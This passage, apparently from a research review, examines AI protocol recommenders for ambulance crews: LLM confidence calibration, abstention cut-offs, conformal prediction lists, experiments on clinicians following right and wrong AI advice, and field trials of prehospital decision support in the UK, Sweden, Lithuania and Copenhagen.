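Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Abstain*, ran a better test of missing evidence by having a language model delete key details from medical exam questions. Deleting these details increased most models' uncertainty much less than adding an explicit option to abstain did. A developer who wants a language model to indicate when it can't choose a protocol should therefore offer "not enough information" as an answer and check that the model selects it when, for example, a crew has not yet measured glucose.

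Stated confidence is also poor at picking out individual errors. In *Performance of the Large Language Models on the Chinese National Nurse Licensure Examination*, GPT-4o gave a confidence of at least 8 out of 10 to 165 of its 166 right answers and to 67 of its 71 wrong ones. Checking only the answers rated below 8 would have caught four of the 71 errors. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026), models' stated confidence averaged 88%, and in a set of questions graded by difficulty, their overconfidence grew as the questions got harder.

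One better signal than the model's stated confidence is the probability it assigns internally to the word or letter it gives as its answer. *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* found that these probabilities predicted correctness better than stated confidence on 2,487 US exam questions. Small models were the worst calibrated, with an average error above 40 percentage points for Phi-3-Mini, compared with below 10 for the larger GPT-4o. This is a concern for ambulances, because a portable device without a network connection can only run a small model.

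Another option is to ask the model the same question several times and count how often its answers agree. For questions about medical images, *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* (2026) found that this rate of agreement was better calibrated than the model's stated confidence, and that rewording the request for a confidence rating did not reliably help. But repeating the question takes more computing time, and the portable computer that runs CognitiveEMS has almost none to spare.

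### The price of abstention

Software can use its scores to abstain, or give no suggestion, when the evidence is too weak. As the 100 invented suggestions illustrate, a higher cut-off score prevents some errors but also withholds some correct suggestions.

| Show a suggestion if it scores | Calls with a suggestion | Wrong suggestions shown | Right suggestions withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anything | 100 | 28 | 0 |
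| 0.6 or more | 80 | 19 | 11 |
| 0.9 or more | 50 | 10 | 32 |

Compared with no cut-off, a cut-off of 0.9 withholds 18 wrong suggestions and 32 right ones. Accuracy on the calls that still get a suggestion rises from 72% to 80%, so a vendor could advertise the higher figure without improving the software. A buyer needs to know both the share of calls that get a suggestion and the accuracy on those calls.

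The balance also depends on who has to decide when the software abstains. An experienced paramedic may lose little, but an EMT facing an unfamiliar emergency may lose help when they most need it, because software tends to be least sure about unusual patients.

### Lists that grow when the software is unsure

Between showing one name and showing none, the software can show a longer list. Conformal prediction is a method of choosing the length of that list so that it contains the right answer at a rate set in advance. For a target of 90%, it works like this:

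1. Developers set aside past calls that the model did not see in training, for example 99 of them.
2. They run the model on each call and note the score it gave to the correct protocol.
3. They sort those 99 scores and take the tenth lowest as the cut-off. Suppose it is 0.30.
4. On a new call, the software lists every protocol that scores at least 0.30.

The guarantee assumes that the new call comes from the same mix of calls as the 99. The score of its correct protocol is then equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. The list omits the correct protocol only if that score is among the ten lowest, which happens 10% of the time. For *n* past calls and an error rate *α*, the cut-off is the *k*th lowest score, where *k* is *α*(*n* + 1) rounded down.

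This works even if the scores are poorly calibrated. If a model often gives correct protocols low scores, the cut-off will be low and the lists will be long, but they will still contain the right protocol 90% of the time.

With a cut-off of 0.30, the invented scores for the confused man at his desk would put three conditions on the list before his glucose reading: stroke (0.62), low blood sugar (0.55) and overdose (0.31). A reading of 38 would shorten the list to low blood sugar (0.94) and overdose (0.34), while a normal reading of 110 would leave stroke and overdose. The list might have only one entry for a clear cardiac arrest and six for a patient with vague symptoms.

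A fixed list of three adds two distractions for the cardiac arrest and cuts the list short for the patient with vague symptoms. Its accuracy also can't be set in advance, only measured in testing. On the written conversations with callers, TeleEMS fell well short of 90% with three names, so a conformal list with that target would have to be longer on some of those calls. The longer list would warn the responder that the choice was uncertain, though experiments would need to test whether people choose well from lists of varying length.

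*Conformal Prediction and Trustworthy AI* (2025) explains that a higher target requires longer lists. If developers cap the list at three names to fit a small screen, they lose the guarantee on every call where the cap shortens the list.

In practice, the rate can also miss the target for a particular type of question. *Mind the Gap* (2025) applied a version of the method to medical questions with a target of about 90%. On the diagnosis questions, the lists from three models contained the right answer 85%, 90% and 95% of the time and averaged 1.1 to 1.4 options. The nearest use in an emergency service is in *Towards Trustworthy AI-Enabled Emergency Medical Dispatch* (2026), which used past data from the Skåne region of Sweden to produce a range of likely ambulance travel times instead of a list of protocols.

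A method can also reach its target without being very useful. *A Leakage-Proof Benchmark and Conformal Selective Triage for Electrohysterogram-Based Preterm Birth Prediction* (2026) used electrical recordings from the uterus to predict whether a birth would be early. The method came close to its 90% target, but 72.7% of its lists included both possible outcomes and so could not be wrong. All the errors must have come from the other 27.3%, which gave a single answer. If the overall rate was exactly 90%, about 37% of those single answers were wrong. If a protocol recommender performed this poorly, a responder would be mistaken to treat a list with only one protocol as near-certain.

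### Why an average guarantee can fail rare protocols

The 90% is an average over all calls. Suppose 95 of every 100 calls involve common protocols and five involve rare ones. If the lists contain the right protocol on 94% of the common calls and only 14% of the rare ones, the average is still 90%. *Conformal Prediction Sets with Improved Conditional Coverage using Trust Scores* (2025) points out that lists can also meet the target when they are right only on the easy calls.

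In *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025), lists of possible diagnoses for skin images included the right answer as often as promised overall, but more often than promised for ordinary moles and less often for every other condition, including melanoma. *Predicted Class Correction* (2026) describes the general pattern, in which the list most often omits the rare label the user most needs to see.

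Ambulance calls probably have the same problem because they are spread over so many protocols. *EgoEMS* (2025) counted protocol use in 15.2 million US records from 2021. The protocol for cardiac chest pain was among the three most used, but its roughly 391,000 uses equal less than 3% of the number of records, so most protocols must be much rarer.

Developers can instead set a separate cut-off for each protocol, so that each has its own guarantee, but this requires enough past cases of every protocol. With a 90% target, the formula needs at least nine held-out cases of a protocol. With fewer, the software has to put that protocol on every list, a rule that *Uncertainty aware prediction from incomplete clinical records* (2026) applies to diagnoses with too few cases. If 15 of the 43 Virginia protocols had fewer than nine held-out cases, every list would include at least those 15. *Conformal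 Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification* (2025) describes the same dilemma for any task with many rare classes. A shared cut-off gives short lists that often miss the rare classes, while separate cut-offs give long lists.

A perfect record on a few cases doesn't solve this. In Li and Yu (2026), *Certify, Report, or Refuse*, a system for skin images made no serious errors on 42 cases of one rare cancer. After correcting for the many tests they ran, the researchers could only rule out error rates above 21.6%. Even a single test at the usual 95% confidence level could only rule out rates above 6.9%, and showing a rate below 5% would take 59 cases without an error. An agency may wait years to see 59 cases of a rare emergency.

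Li and Yu also point out that a list can contain the right diagnosis and still lead to a harmful action. On chest X-rays, they added a penalty for taking no action when a patient was probably ill. The share of ill patients for whom the system recommended no action fell from 4.68% to 0.54%. But the system also recommended more action than other patients needed, and its average loss, by the researchers' own measure, tripled. For a protocol recommender, this could mean giving more weight to a dangerous condition when the list leads straight to a treatment.

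### When past calibration stops holding

Calibration results and conformal guarantees depend on new calls resembling the ones used to produce them. There is little direct evidence on how far protocol recommenders drift when new calls differ, but some of the causes are predictable.

Confidence scores can become less reliable when a tool moves to another agency with different patients and local habits. Hospital tools face a similar problem. Li and Yu include a system applied to eye photographs from a different source than its training images. They recalibrated it on the new images but do not list it among the systems that met a 5% limit on serious errors. The system had few severe cases to learn from. The safest course for an agency is to recalibrate on its own calls and accept that its rare protocols will remain untested.

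When a medical director revises a protocol, the labels on past calls may no longer be correct. A new protocol has no past calls. *Predicted Class Correction* proposes estimating a cut-off for such a class from its description and the cut-offs of classes that have data. Nobody appears to have tried this on EMS protocols.

CognitiveEMS computes its confidence score before its age rule picks the adult or child version of a protocol, so the score does not include the chance that the speech recogniser got the age wrong. If the recogniser transcribes "fifteen" as "fifty", the system recommends the adult protocol for a teenager, and the confidence score does not drop.

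Evidence on language and accent is missing. Weerasinghe and colleagues included a range of accents in the synthetic speech they used for training, but do not report calibration, or even accuracy, by accent. A crew that speaks another language on scene is even further from the test conditions.

There is at least indirect evidence about noise. CognitiveEMS was less accurate on recordings than on written reports, and its protocol model receives only the transcribed text, with no measure of how reliable the transcription is. If its scores stayed as high on the recordings as on the reports, they overstated its accuracy by a further 12 to 17 percentage points. Weerasinghe and colleagues do not report the scores, which may have fallen along with accuracy.

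Shu and colleagues traced some errors to missing vital signs but left the effect of missing information on confidence for future work. One possible remedy is to set separate cut-offs for patients depending on which measurements are missing. In *Missingness-Aware Conformal Prediction Under Cross-Hospital Distribution Shift* (2026), this changed the list for about 1% of intensive-care patients with one model and 4.5% with another. The gain may be larger in an ambulance, where a single missing glucose reading can swap the top two protocols.

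If the crew's choice is treated as the correct answer, even a perfectly calibrated score gives only the chance that the software agrees with the crew. Using the software could distort this measure, because once crews see the suggestions, some will follow wrong ones and record them as their own choice. The scores would then seem better calibrated than before, even if the software made just as many mistakes. To detect this, an agency would need physicians to review a sample of calls without seeing the software's suggestions.

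## Experiments on how people use right and wrong advice

A suggestion can help or misdirect treatment only if the responder follows it. *A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care* describes two kinds of error that automation bias produces, commission and omission. In an error of commission, the user follows wrong advice. For example, the glasses show "stroke" for the confused man at his desk, and the crew skips the glucose test. In an error of omission, the user fails to act because the software gave no prompt, as when a crew disregards the bottle of tablets because "overdose" never appeared.

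The opposite mistake is under-reliance, which means rejecting good advice. For example, the glasses might correctly show "low blood sugar", but the crew still assumes a stroke because the dispatch note mentioned one.

Nobody appears to have published an experiment that deliberately gave paramedics or EMTs wrong protocol suggestions. The closest evidence comes from studies of hospital emergency staff, physicians working on written cases, and radiologists.

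### Emergency staff working against the clock

Lu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of a Decision-Support Interface on Mental Workload and Stress*, came closest to testing a ranked list with ambulance crews. In Taiwan, 35 EMTs with less than three years' service chose hospitals for simulated stroke patients, once with the usual dispatch orders and once with software that ranked the hospitals. Each session lasted 12 minutes, with distracting noise. The EMTs' ratings of their own workload fell from 62.5 to 35.5 out of 100 with the software, and heart-rate measurements also suggested less strain. The researchers did not measure whether the EMTs chose the right hospital, and they did not include deliberately wrong rankings. The lower workload could mean that the software did the tedious part of the job, or that the EMTs checked less.

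In *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested wrong advice with 35 participants, who were surgeons and emergency and critical-care staff from six US health systems. The participants decided whether injured children in 12 simulated cases needed a blood transfusion or neurosurgery. A recording described each case in the order of an ambulance crew's report, and a countdown limited the time. In half the cases, the screen summarised the findings and, when the recording ended, gave a risk estimate and a recommendation. In the other half, participants saw only the summary or had no help. The researchers made a quarter of the recommendations wrong.

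The odds of a correct decision were 1.8 times as high with recommendations as with no help, but the recommendations can't explain all of that gain. Many participants settled on an answer while the recording was still playing, before any recommendation appeared. Those early answers were right 64% of the time in cases with recommendations and 56% of the time in cases with no help. The summary probably doesn't explain this difference, because early answers were right only 55% of the time when participants had the summary alone. Chance probably accounts for part of it.

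Participants who had already chosen an answer seldom changed it. They corrected only 15 of the 66 wrong decisions they had made before seeing a right recommendation, and abandoned only 2 of the 31 right decisions they had made before seeing a wrong one. Under-reliance was therefore the more common problem in this experiment. The few participants who had not yet decided may have been more easily misled by wrong recommendations. After seeing one, they got 6 of 12 decisions right, which is no better than guessing on a yes-or-no question.

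### Errors in the advice

Physicians can follow wrong advice even after training in how language models fail. *Trust or Verify* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) describes the plan for a trial of this in Pakistan, and *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* gives the results. The 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT-4o. For half the physicians, the researchers deliberately put errors into the advice for three of the cases.

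The group with error-free advice put the right diagnosis first in 90.5% of cases, and the group with flawed advice did so in 76.1%. The second group's advice was wrong in only three of the six cases, so its accuracy on those three was about 29 points lower if the two groups did equally well on the rest. According to NEJM Clinician, only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on those who read the wrong advice may have been larger. The trial had no group without AI, so it cannot show whether the physicians would have done better with no advice.

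In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) used a language model's own mistakes instead of planted ones. Forty-six physicians in dermatology each answered 16 questions, then saw the model's answers with sources and could change their own answers. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

In the published counts, the model was right on 644 of the 736 answers, or 87.5%. On those, the physicians went from 73% right before the advice to 90% after it. On the 92 where the model was wrong, they fell from 52% to 34%. Their lower starting score on those 92 means that the model tended to fail on questions the physicians also found hard, so comparing 90% with 34% would make wrong advice look more harmful than it was.

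Under-reliance again led to more wrong answers than automation bias. The physicians rejected right advice and kept a wrong answer 61 times, and gave up a right answer for wrong advice 17 times. They would have scored 87.5% by copying the model every time, though nobody could have known that in advance. Copying would be a poor policy for software that is right on 60% of calls.

*Augmentation or erosion* reviews an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which radiologists did much worse. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

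| Participants and task | No advice | Right advice | Wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital emergency staff, timed trauma decisions | 55–56% | 65% | 51% |
| Physicians, dermatology questions | 71% | 90% | 34% |
| Inexperienced radiologists, mammograms | – | 80% | 20% |
| Very experienced radiologists, mammograms | – | 82% | 46% |

The first row counts only decisions participants submitted after seeing a recommendation. Mastrianni and colleagues found no significant difference between right and wrong recommendations, but their test also included decisions participants made before the recommendation appeared.

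People sometimes make the same error as an AI without having seen its advice. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) measured how often this happened among thirteen Spanish family physicians. They held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients while an assistant listened and updated a list of likely diagnoses, which the physicians could see in 140 of the consultations. When the assistant's leading suggestions were wrong, the physicians' first diagnosis matched one of them 57% of the time if they could see the list and 40% if they could not, so most of the matching errors would probably have occurred anyway. The difference of about 17 points could be chance. One of the researchers is affiliated with the company that makes the assistant.

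### Explanations, sources and warning lights

Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025) describes an experiment in which 450 nursing students and 12 nurses rated their concern for patients who might be about to deteriorate. Accurate AI predictions improved their performance by 50% to 60%. The most inaccurate ones worsened it by more than 100%, which presumably means that participants worried more about stable patients than about those in danger. Some participants also saw notes marking the relevant data, including data that contradicted the prediction. These notes had very little influence compared with the prediction, which appeared as a solid red bar. This result is discouraging because developers often propose explanations as the remedy for automation bias, on the theory that users who see the reasoning can spot the error.

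*AI Consilium* (2026) summarises two further studies. Jabbour and colleagues found that systematically biased suggestions lowered clinicians' accuracy and that visual explanations did not remove the effect. Umerenkov and colleagues found that explanations made physicians more likely to agree with a diagnosis, even though the explanations contained errors.

Physicians were also more likely to give up their own answer when a cited source seemed to support the model's, whether the model was right or wrong. Chanda and colleagues asked the physicians whether each source supported the model's answer. When a physician's first answer was wrong and the model's was right, the physician switched 77% of the time if at least one source seemed supportive and 34% of the time if none did. When the physician was right and the model was wrong, 35% (8 of 23) kept their own answer if at least one source seemed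 supportive, compared with 92% (23 of 25) if none did. The sources may not have caused all of the difference, because physicians who already found an answer persuasive may have been more likely to judge its sources supportive.

A protocol recommender could easily have the same problem. If it wrongly suggests stroke for the man at his desk and shows the approved stroke page, the page will list slurred speech and confusion, and he has both. The match looks like confirmation, although both signs also fit low blood sugar. A more useful screen would show evidence against the suggestion, such as his sweating, or missing information, such as a glucose reading. The nursing experiment suggests that even this may fail if the name of the protocol dominates the display.

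One recent trial of a warning had a better result. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026), 72 physicians received advice from ChatGPT-5.1 on six cases, again with errors in three. Half the physicians also saw the model's accuracy on a standard test and, for each case, an accuracy rating and a traffic light calculated from the judgements of three other language models. Their reasoning scores were 7.6 points higher than the other half's (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial tested the parts of the warning together, so it is unclear which helped. A traffic light can also be wrong, and the portable computer that runs CognitiveEMS could not run three more models. Still, the result suggests that physicians can use a warning about a particular case when they do not have to work it out from an explanation.

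### Instructions and flags

The wording of the advice can matter as much as its content. In *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues (2022) showed 438 clinicians and 516 other people eight summaries of calls to a fictitious crisis line. Each call concerned a man in a mental health emergency, and participants chose between sending medical help and calling the police. The researchers varied the man's race and religion at random and trained one of two language models to suggest the police more often for African-American and Muslim men.

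Some participants saw an instruction, such as "our model thinks you should call for police help". Others saw only a flag that the model had detected a risk of violence.

Without AI, participants showed no significant bias. When clinicians received instructions from the biased model, their odds of calling the police were about 1.5 times as high for African-American men as for white men, and about 1.5 times as high for Muslim men as for others. The flags produced no such difference. Non-clinicians behaved much like the clinicians, so clinical training gave little protection against the biased instructions.

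Flags also weaken the effect of good advice. The unbiased model's instruction to call the police multiplied clinicians' odds of doing so by 2.7, but its flag multiplied them by only 1.6. Adam and colleagues measured unequal treatment rather than correct decisions, so the experiment does not show that flags make people more accurate. In the trauma experiment, the summary without a recommendation was not significantly better than no help.

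A recommender could flag "confused, sweating, no glucose reading" instead of suggesting "stroke protocol". *Owning Decisions* cautions that descriptive information is not neutral either, and a surgeon in the trauma experiment worried that a summary could emphasise the wrong finding. A screen that reported the slurred speech but left out the sweating would steer the crew towards stroke without naming it. The flag's practical advantage for a responder is that it points to the missing glucose test.

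### One suggestion or several

The accuracy of responder and software together depends on how the responder treats right and wrong lists. For a list of three protocols, it is

a₁k + (a₃ − a₁)s + (1 − a₃)r.

Here *a₁* and *a₃* are the software's top-1 and top-3 accuracy. The responder keeps a correct first suggestion with probability *k*. If the correct protocol is second or third, the responder finds it with probability *s*. If it is missing from the list, the responder rejects all three and chooses correctly with probability *r*.

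With 0.765 and 0.904 from the Virginia reports, and invented values of 0.95 for *k*, 0.5 for *s* and 0.2 for *r*, the result is

0.765 × 0.95 + 0.139 × 0.5 + 0.096 × 0.2 = 0.727 + 0.070 + 0.019 ≈ 0.82.

The table changes one of the invented values at a time.

| Responder | k | s | r | Joint accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting values | 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.82 |
| Usually finds the right protocol lower down | 0.95 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.86 |
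| Seldom looks past the first name | 0.95 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.77 |
| Often rejects a list that lacks the right protocol | 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.84 |
| Always picks something from the list | 0.95 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.80 |
| Often drops a right first suggestion | 0.85 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.74 |

The last responder does worse than the software alone, which is right 76.5% of the time. Because most first suggestions are right, a drop of 0.1 in *k* lowers accuracy by 7.7 percentage points, while the same drop in *s* or *r* lowers it by only 1.4 or 1.0. Training that makes crews suspicious of every suggestion could therefore do more harm than good, at least if all mistakes are equally serious.

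These weights change when the software is less accurate. On ten spoken narratives, measured accuracy was 0.60 for the top suggestion and 0.75 for the list. With those figures, the starting values give a joint accuracy of only 0.70. Raising *r* from 0.2 to 0.5 adds 7.5 points instead of 2.9, because the list lacks the right protocol on a quarter of calls.

To compare the list with a single suggestion, let *q* be the chance that a responder who sees only one wrong name rejects it and chooses correctly. If *k* stays the same, the list is better when

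(a₃ − a₁)s + (1 − a₃)r > (1 − a₁)q.

With the Virginia figures and the starting values, the list gives higher joint accuracy than a single name as long as *q* is below about 0.38. For a new EMT who would recover from only one wrong suggestion in five, the list raises joint accuracy from 0.77 to 0.82. A paramedic who would recover from half of them reaches 0.84 with a single name, and would do worse with the list if *s* and *r* stayed at their starting values. A good paramedic would normally also be better at using a list, so the list would lower accuracy only if it misled the paramedic, either because a wrong runner-up looked convincing or because the paramedic assumed that one of the three suggestions must be right.

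A longer list has the same benefit and the same risk. In the TeleEMS test on 42 written conversations, top-1, top-3 and top-5 accuracy were 0.60, 0.76 and 0.90. With the starting values, joint accuracy is 0.70 for three names and 0.74 for five. But if reading five names lowers *k* to 0.90 and *s* to 0.4, joint accuracy drops to 0.68, which is lower than with three names.

No experiment has measured *k*, *s* and *r* for ambulance crews. For a single suggestion, the dermatology study found a *k* of 0.90 and a *q* of 0.34. If crews behaved the same way with software that is right 76.5% of the time, their joint accuracy would be about 0.76, no better than if they always followed the software. This is only a rough indication, because crews have different skills and face different choices, but it shows how easily rejecting right suggestions can cancel the benefit of rejecting wrong ones.

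Experiments with lists have mostly used lay people. *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (2024) reports a test in which 450 paid participants did three classification tasks with no list, a list of fixed length or a conformal list, which is longer when the prediction is less certain. The fixed and conformal lists contained the right answer equally often. Participants mostly did better with fixed lists than with no list, and they did better with conformal lists than with fixed ones on all three tasks, perhaps because conformal lists were shorter on average and their length showed how certain the prediction was. Participants also answered fastest with conformal lists on two tasks, but on the third they were fastest with no list. *Improving Expert Predictions with Conformal Prediction* (2022) also favours lists of varying length, based on estimates of how often experts would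 succeed with each kind of list.

In the Spanish consultations, physicians made their own lists of up to three diagnoses, which included the right one 75% of the time with the assistant and 65% without it. But when the right diagnosis was on their list, they ranked it first about equally often, 75% of the time with the assistant and 78% without. The assistant seems to have helped them think of the right condition but not to rank it above the others. This limit matters for first responders because a crew often has to begin treating one condition, whereas a family physician can order tests for three.

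### Experience and trust

Less experienced people tend to lose more accuracy from wrong advice. In the mammogram study, wrong advice lowered accuracy by 60 points among inexperienced readers and by 37 points even among very experienced ones. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a study of people interpreting X-rays, found that right feedback raised accuracy by about 13 points both among students and across all participants. Wrong feedback lowered it by 9.6 points among students and by 4.8 points overall.

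Beginners may also gain the most from advice. In the study by Cusacovich and colleagues, accuracy with the assistant rose by 35 points among the physicians who did worst without it and hardly changed among the best. Some of that pattern is a statistical artefact, because the researchers identified the weakest physicians by their results in the unassisted consultations, and anyone who had bad luck in those would seem to improve in the assisted ones. The same problem affects their finding that the assistant helped on the hardest cases and did slight harm on the easiest.

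Users cannot easily tell when advice has helped them. In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, 65 of 185 medical students became more accurate after using AI and 26 became less accurate. Both groups rated the AI as more influential than students whose accuracy stayed the same did. An agency will therefore learn little about whether a recommender improves its crews' choices by asking them if it is useful.

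*Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* found that dermatologists who trusted the system more were more likely to accept its advice, whether it was right or wrong. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, most physicians, whatever they thought of AI, gave more treatment to patients whom a system had wrongly classified as sensitive to a drug, so telling crews to be sceptical is unlikely to be enough.

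### Judging first, and judging in a hurry

One way to protect a responder's own judgement is to ask for it before showing the suggestion. Mastrianni and colleagues review studies of this approach and conclude that it can make people less likely to accept both right and wrong advice. People also find such systems less useful. In the team's own experiment, participants who had already answered resisted nearly all the wrong recommendations and most of the right ones. In the formula, judging first raises *r* and lowers *k*, so this approach suits dangerous treatments and unreliable software better than routine calls.

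The timing of AI advice may matter less when people have time to think. *AI Consilium* describes a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues in which clinicians consulted AI either before or after forming their own opinion. Both methods improved diagnosis compared with conventional resources.

Time pressure seems to make people stick with the first answer they see or form. In one study that Mastrianni and colleagues review, people saw a prediction at the start, and those with less time were less likely to reject it when it was wrong. In another, people gave their own answer first, and those with less time were less likely to change it after seeing the advice. A third study, on choosing medicines, found that when time was short, showing the advice first led to faster answers with similar accuracy. The participants in all three studies were lay people. If crews behave the same way, a hurried responder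 will stick with the glasses' suggestion if it appears quickly, and with the dispatch note's "possible stroke" if it doesn't.

A responder can form a judgment first with little effort by naming the suspected condition to a partner before looking at the display. This works only if the display stays blank until then. The assistant in the Spanish study showed its suggestions throughout the consultation, as CognitiveEMS does, and consultations took about 35 seconds longer on average. That delay is minor in a clinic but could matter for a patient who has stopped breathing.

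### From the test room to the ambulance

Wrong advice has pulled trained people away from right answers in so many tasks that it very likely does the same to ambulance crews. The size of the effect does not carry over, because crews have more ways to catch a mistake. A radiologist has only the image, while a crew can measure glucose, repeat the blood pressure or ask the patient's colleague what the tablets are. The patient's response to treatment can also show whether they chose correctly. Crews usually work in pairs, and a partner who hasn't seen the screen may notice the mistake.

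Other differences make an ambulance riskier. None of the physicians in these trials had both hands occupied with a patient. The trauma decisions were yes-or-no questions, so participants who rejected a wrong recommendation automatically had the right answer, whereas a paramedic who rejects "stroke" must still choose among dozens of other protocols. Participants in the trauma experiment also worried about the legal consequences of ignoring the system, a concern that could affect an EMT more than a surgeon.

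Planted errors affected a quarter to a half of the advice in these experiments. The first suggestion from CognitiveEMS was wrong about that often in tests, so the rate is plausible for protocol recommenders, despite the common objection that a real product would make far fewer errors. Errors spread over months of calls may be harder to catch than errors in a one-hour test, because the responder has had more time to learn that the first suggestion is usually right.

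An agency or university could measure *k*, *s* and *r* with paramedics and a training mannequin, but it would have to put errors in the software's lists deliberately. The right protocol would be missing from the list in only about one ordinary case in ten, so even 100 cases would give almost no information about *r*. A test with 50 lists that omit the right protocol, mixed among enough good ones to keep the software believable, would give a usable estimate. The test should also include a group with no software. The trial with error-free and flawed ChatGPT advice had no such group.

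## Trials of decision support in ambulances and dispatch centres

In the main randomised trial of decision support for ambulance crews, paramedics seldom used it. On a real call, a paramedic can leave the tablet in the ambulance, whereas participants in a laboratory test usually see the advice whether they want it or not.

### Older people who had fallen

Snooks, Carter and colleagues (2014), in *Support and Assessment for Fall Emergency Referrals (SAFER 1)*, tested a computerised tool in two UK ambulance services in 2009 and 2010. Paramedics called to someone aged 65 or over who had fallen entered the history and examination findings on a tablet. The software recommended either taking the patient to hospital or leaving them at home with a referral to a falls service, a community team working to prevent further falls. The trial was cluster-randomised, meaning that paramedics rather than individual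 patients were randomly assigned to work with or without the tool. Of the 409 eligible paramedics, 42 volunteered, and the analysis covers 36 of them and 779 patients.

Paramedics who had the tool used it for only 54 of their 436 patients, or 12.4%. The rate was 24% in the service that already kept electronic records and 2% in the one where the tablets were new. One paramedic accounted for 22 of the 54 uses.

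Even so, paramedics with the tool referred 9.6% of their patients to a falls service, compared with 5.0% in the other group. Of their 42 referrals, 30 were for patients on whom nobody had used the software. At the other group's rate, they would have made about 22 referrals, so the trial produced roughly 20 extra ones, slightly more than half of them without the software. Snooks and colleagues suggest that the training, or using the tool on other patients, changed how paramedics worked in general. A short course about the falls service might have achieved much of the increase on its own, but no group received only the training.

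Patients showed no clear benefit within a month. Among those whose paramedic had the tool, 34.6% had another emergency contact or died, compared with 29.1% of the others. The paper concludes that safety did not differ, but the data can't establish that. The 95% confidence interval for the odds runs from 7% lower to 72% higher with the tool, so the trial could not rule out some harm. Ambulances also spent 8.9 minutes longer on each job when paramedics had the tool.

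Porter, Dale and colleagues (2018), in *Implementation and use of computerised clinical decision support (CCDS)*, interviewed 20 of the 22 paramedics assigned to the tool in the trial. Some had given up using it because of lost signal, flat batteries or missing printer paper. The software was separate from the patient record, so they had to remember to open it. Many found it too basic, and one said that in a disagreement, "I'm going to every time default to my idea". In one service, paramedics feared that managers would blame them if a patient they left at home on a computer's advice came to harm.

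Some paramedics opened the software only after deciding what to do, either to save time or to have a record that supported the decision. Others used it mainly for patients they already thought were safe to leave. Paramedics left 65% of patients at home when they used the software (54 patients), compared with 39% when they had it but did not use it. Their choice of when to use it probably explains this large difference, and the software may have changed few of the decisions. It was still somewhat useful as a checklist, and one paramedic valued its prompt about an electrocardiogram at three or four in the morning.

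### Completing more of the steps

Decision support had a clearer effect on what crews recorded in a Swedish study. *The effect of a Computerised Decision Support System (CDSS) on compliance* (Andersson Hagiwara, Suserud and colleagues, 2014) followed ten staff at one ambulance station before and after they received a handheld guide to assessing patients. The software took them through the airway, breathing and circulation, then the patient's history. After they chose the main symptom, it listed possible diagnoses, each linked to the local treatment guideline.

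The study was an interrupted time series, a design in which researchers measure the same thing every week and look for a jump that the earlier trend cannot explain. A researcher checked the records of 175 patients from before the software was introduced and 196 from after it for 33 assessment steps, without knowing which period each record came from. Compliance was steady at about 53%, then rose by about 10 percentage points, or roughly three more steps per patient, and stayed there. Time on scene had already been rising slowly, and it did not jump when the software was introduced.

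Part of the gain may have been better record-keeping. The researcher counted any step missing from the record as not done, and crews had to document each patient twice, first in the new software and later in the usual system. A nurse who has just filled in the time of the patient's last meal is more likely to write it down again. The study had no comparison station, so other changes that winter could also have contributed.

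The same software had raised compliance from 60% to 80% in an earlier simulation with two cases. The gain on real calls was about half as large. Although the two studies measured compliance differently, this is a reason for caution about simulation results.

*Electronic field protocols for prehospital care quality improvement in Lithuania* (Paliokaite, Dambrauskas and colleagues, 2023) reports a study in which 16 experienced practitioners worked through 12 simulated emergencies, with an electronic protocol in some, chosen at random, and from memory in the rest. Across 190 sessions, they completed 85% of the checklist with a protocol and 60% without one. The improvement was statistically significant in every scenario except childbirth and the resuscitation of a child.

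The researchers gave the practitioners the right protocol and 15 minutes to prepare with it, and had based the checklists on the same guidelines as the protocols. The experiment is therefore good evidence that people do more of what they have just read, but it did not test whether they would have chosen the right protocol themselves. Paliokaite and colleagues cite a study by McMillan and colleagues of simulated cardiac arrests in children, in which printed aids failed to prompt participants to start CPR, possibly because they had picked up the wrong aid.

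Neither study measured whether patients did better, and higher compliance doesn't guarantee that they would. A crew that chose the wrong protocol could complete every step of it and score 100%. If all steps count equally, asking about the last meal also earns as much credit as checking the airway.

Even useful referrals may help too few patients for a trial to detect the benefit. In the UK trial, the paramedics with the tool made 4.6 more referrals per 100 patients. Snooks and colleagues cite a review in which falls services reduced falls by 24%. About 60% of the patients who answered their questionnaire had fallen again within the month. If each referral had cut that risk by 24% immediately, the extra referrals would have spared fewer than one patient in 100 another fall. The researchers had planned the trial to detect a drop of 10 per 100 patients in deaths or repeat emergency calls for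 falls.

### Cardiac arrest alerts in Copenhagen

The best evidence on a model that is more accurate than the people it advises comes from Copenhagen's emergency call centre. Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues ran a randomised trial there in 2018 and 2019, reported in *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (2021). A model analysed each call as it happened and recalculated the probability of cardiac arrest every second. When the probability passed a threshold, the system randomly either showed the dispatcher an alert or hid it. Dispatchers were free to ignore the alerts.

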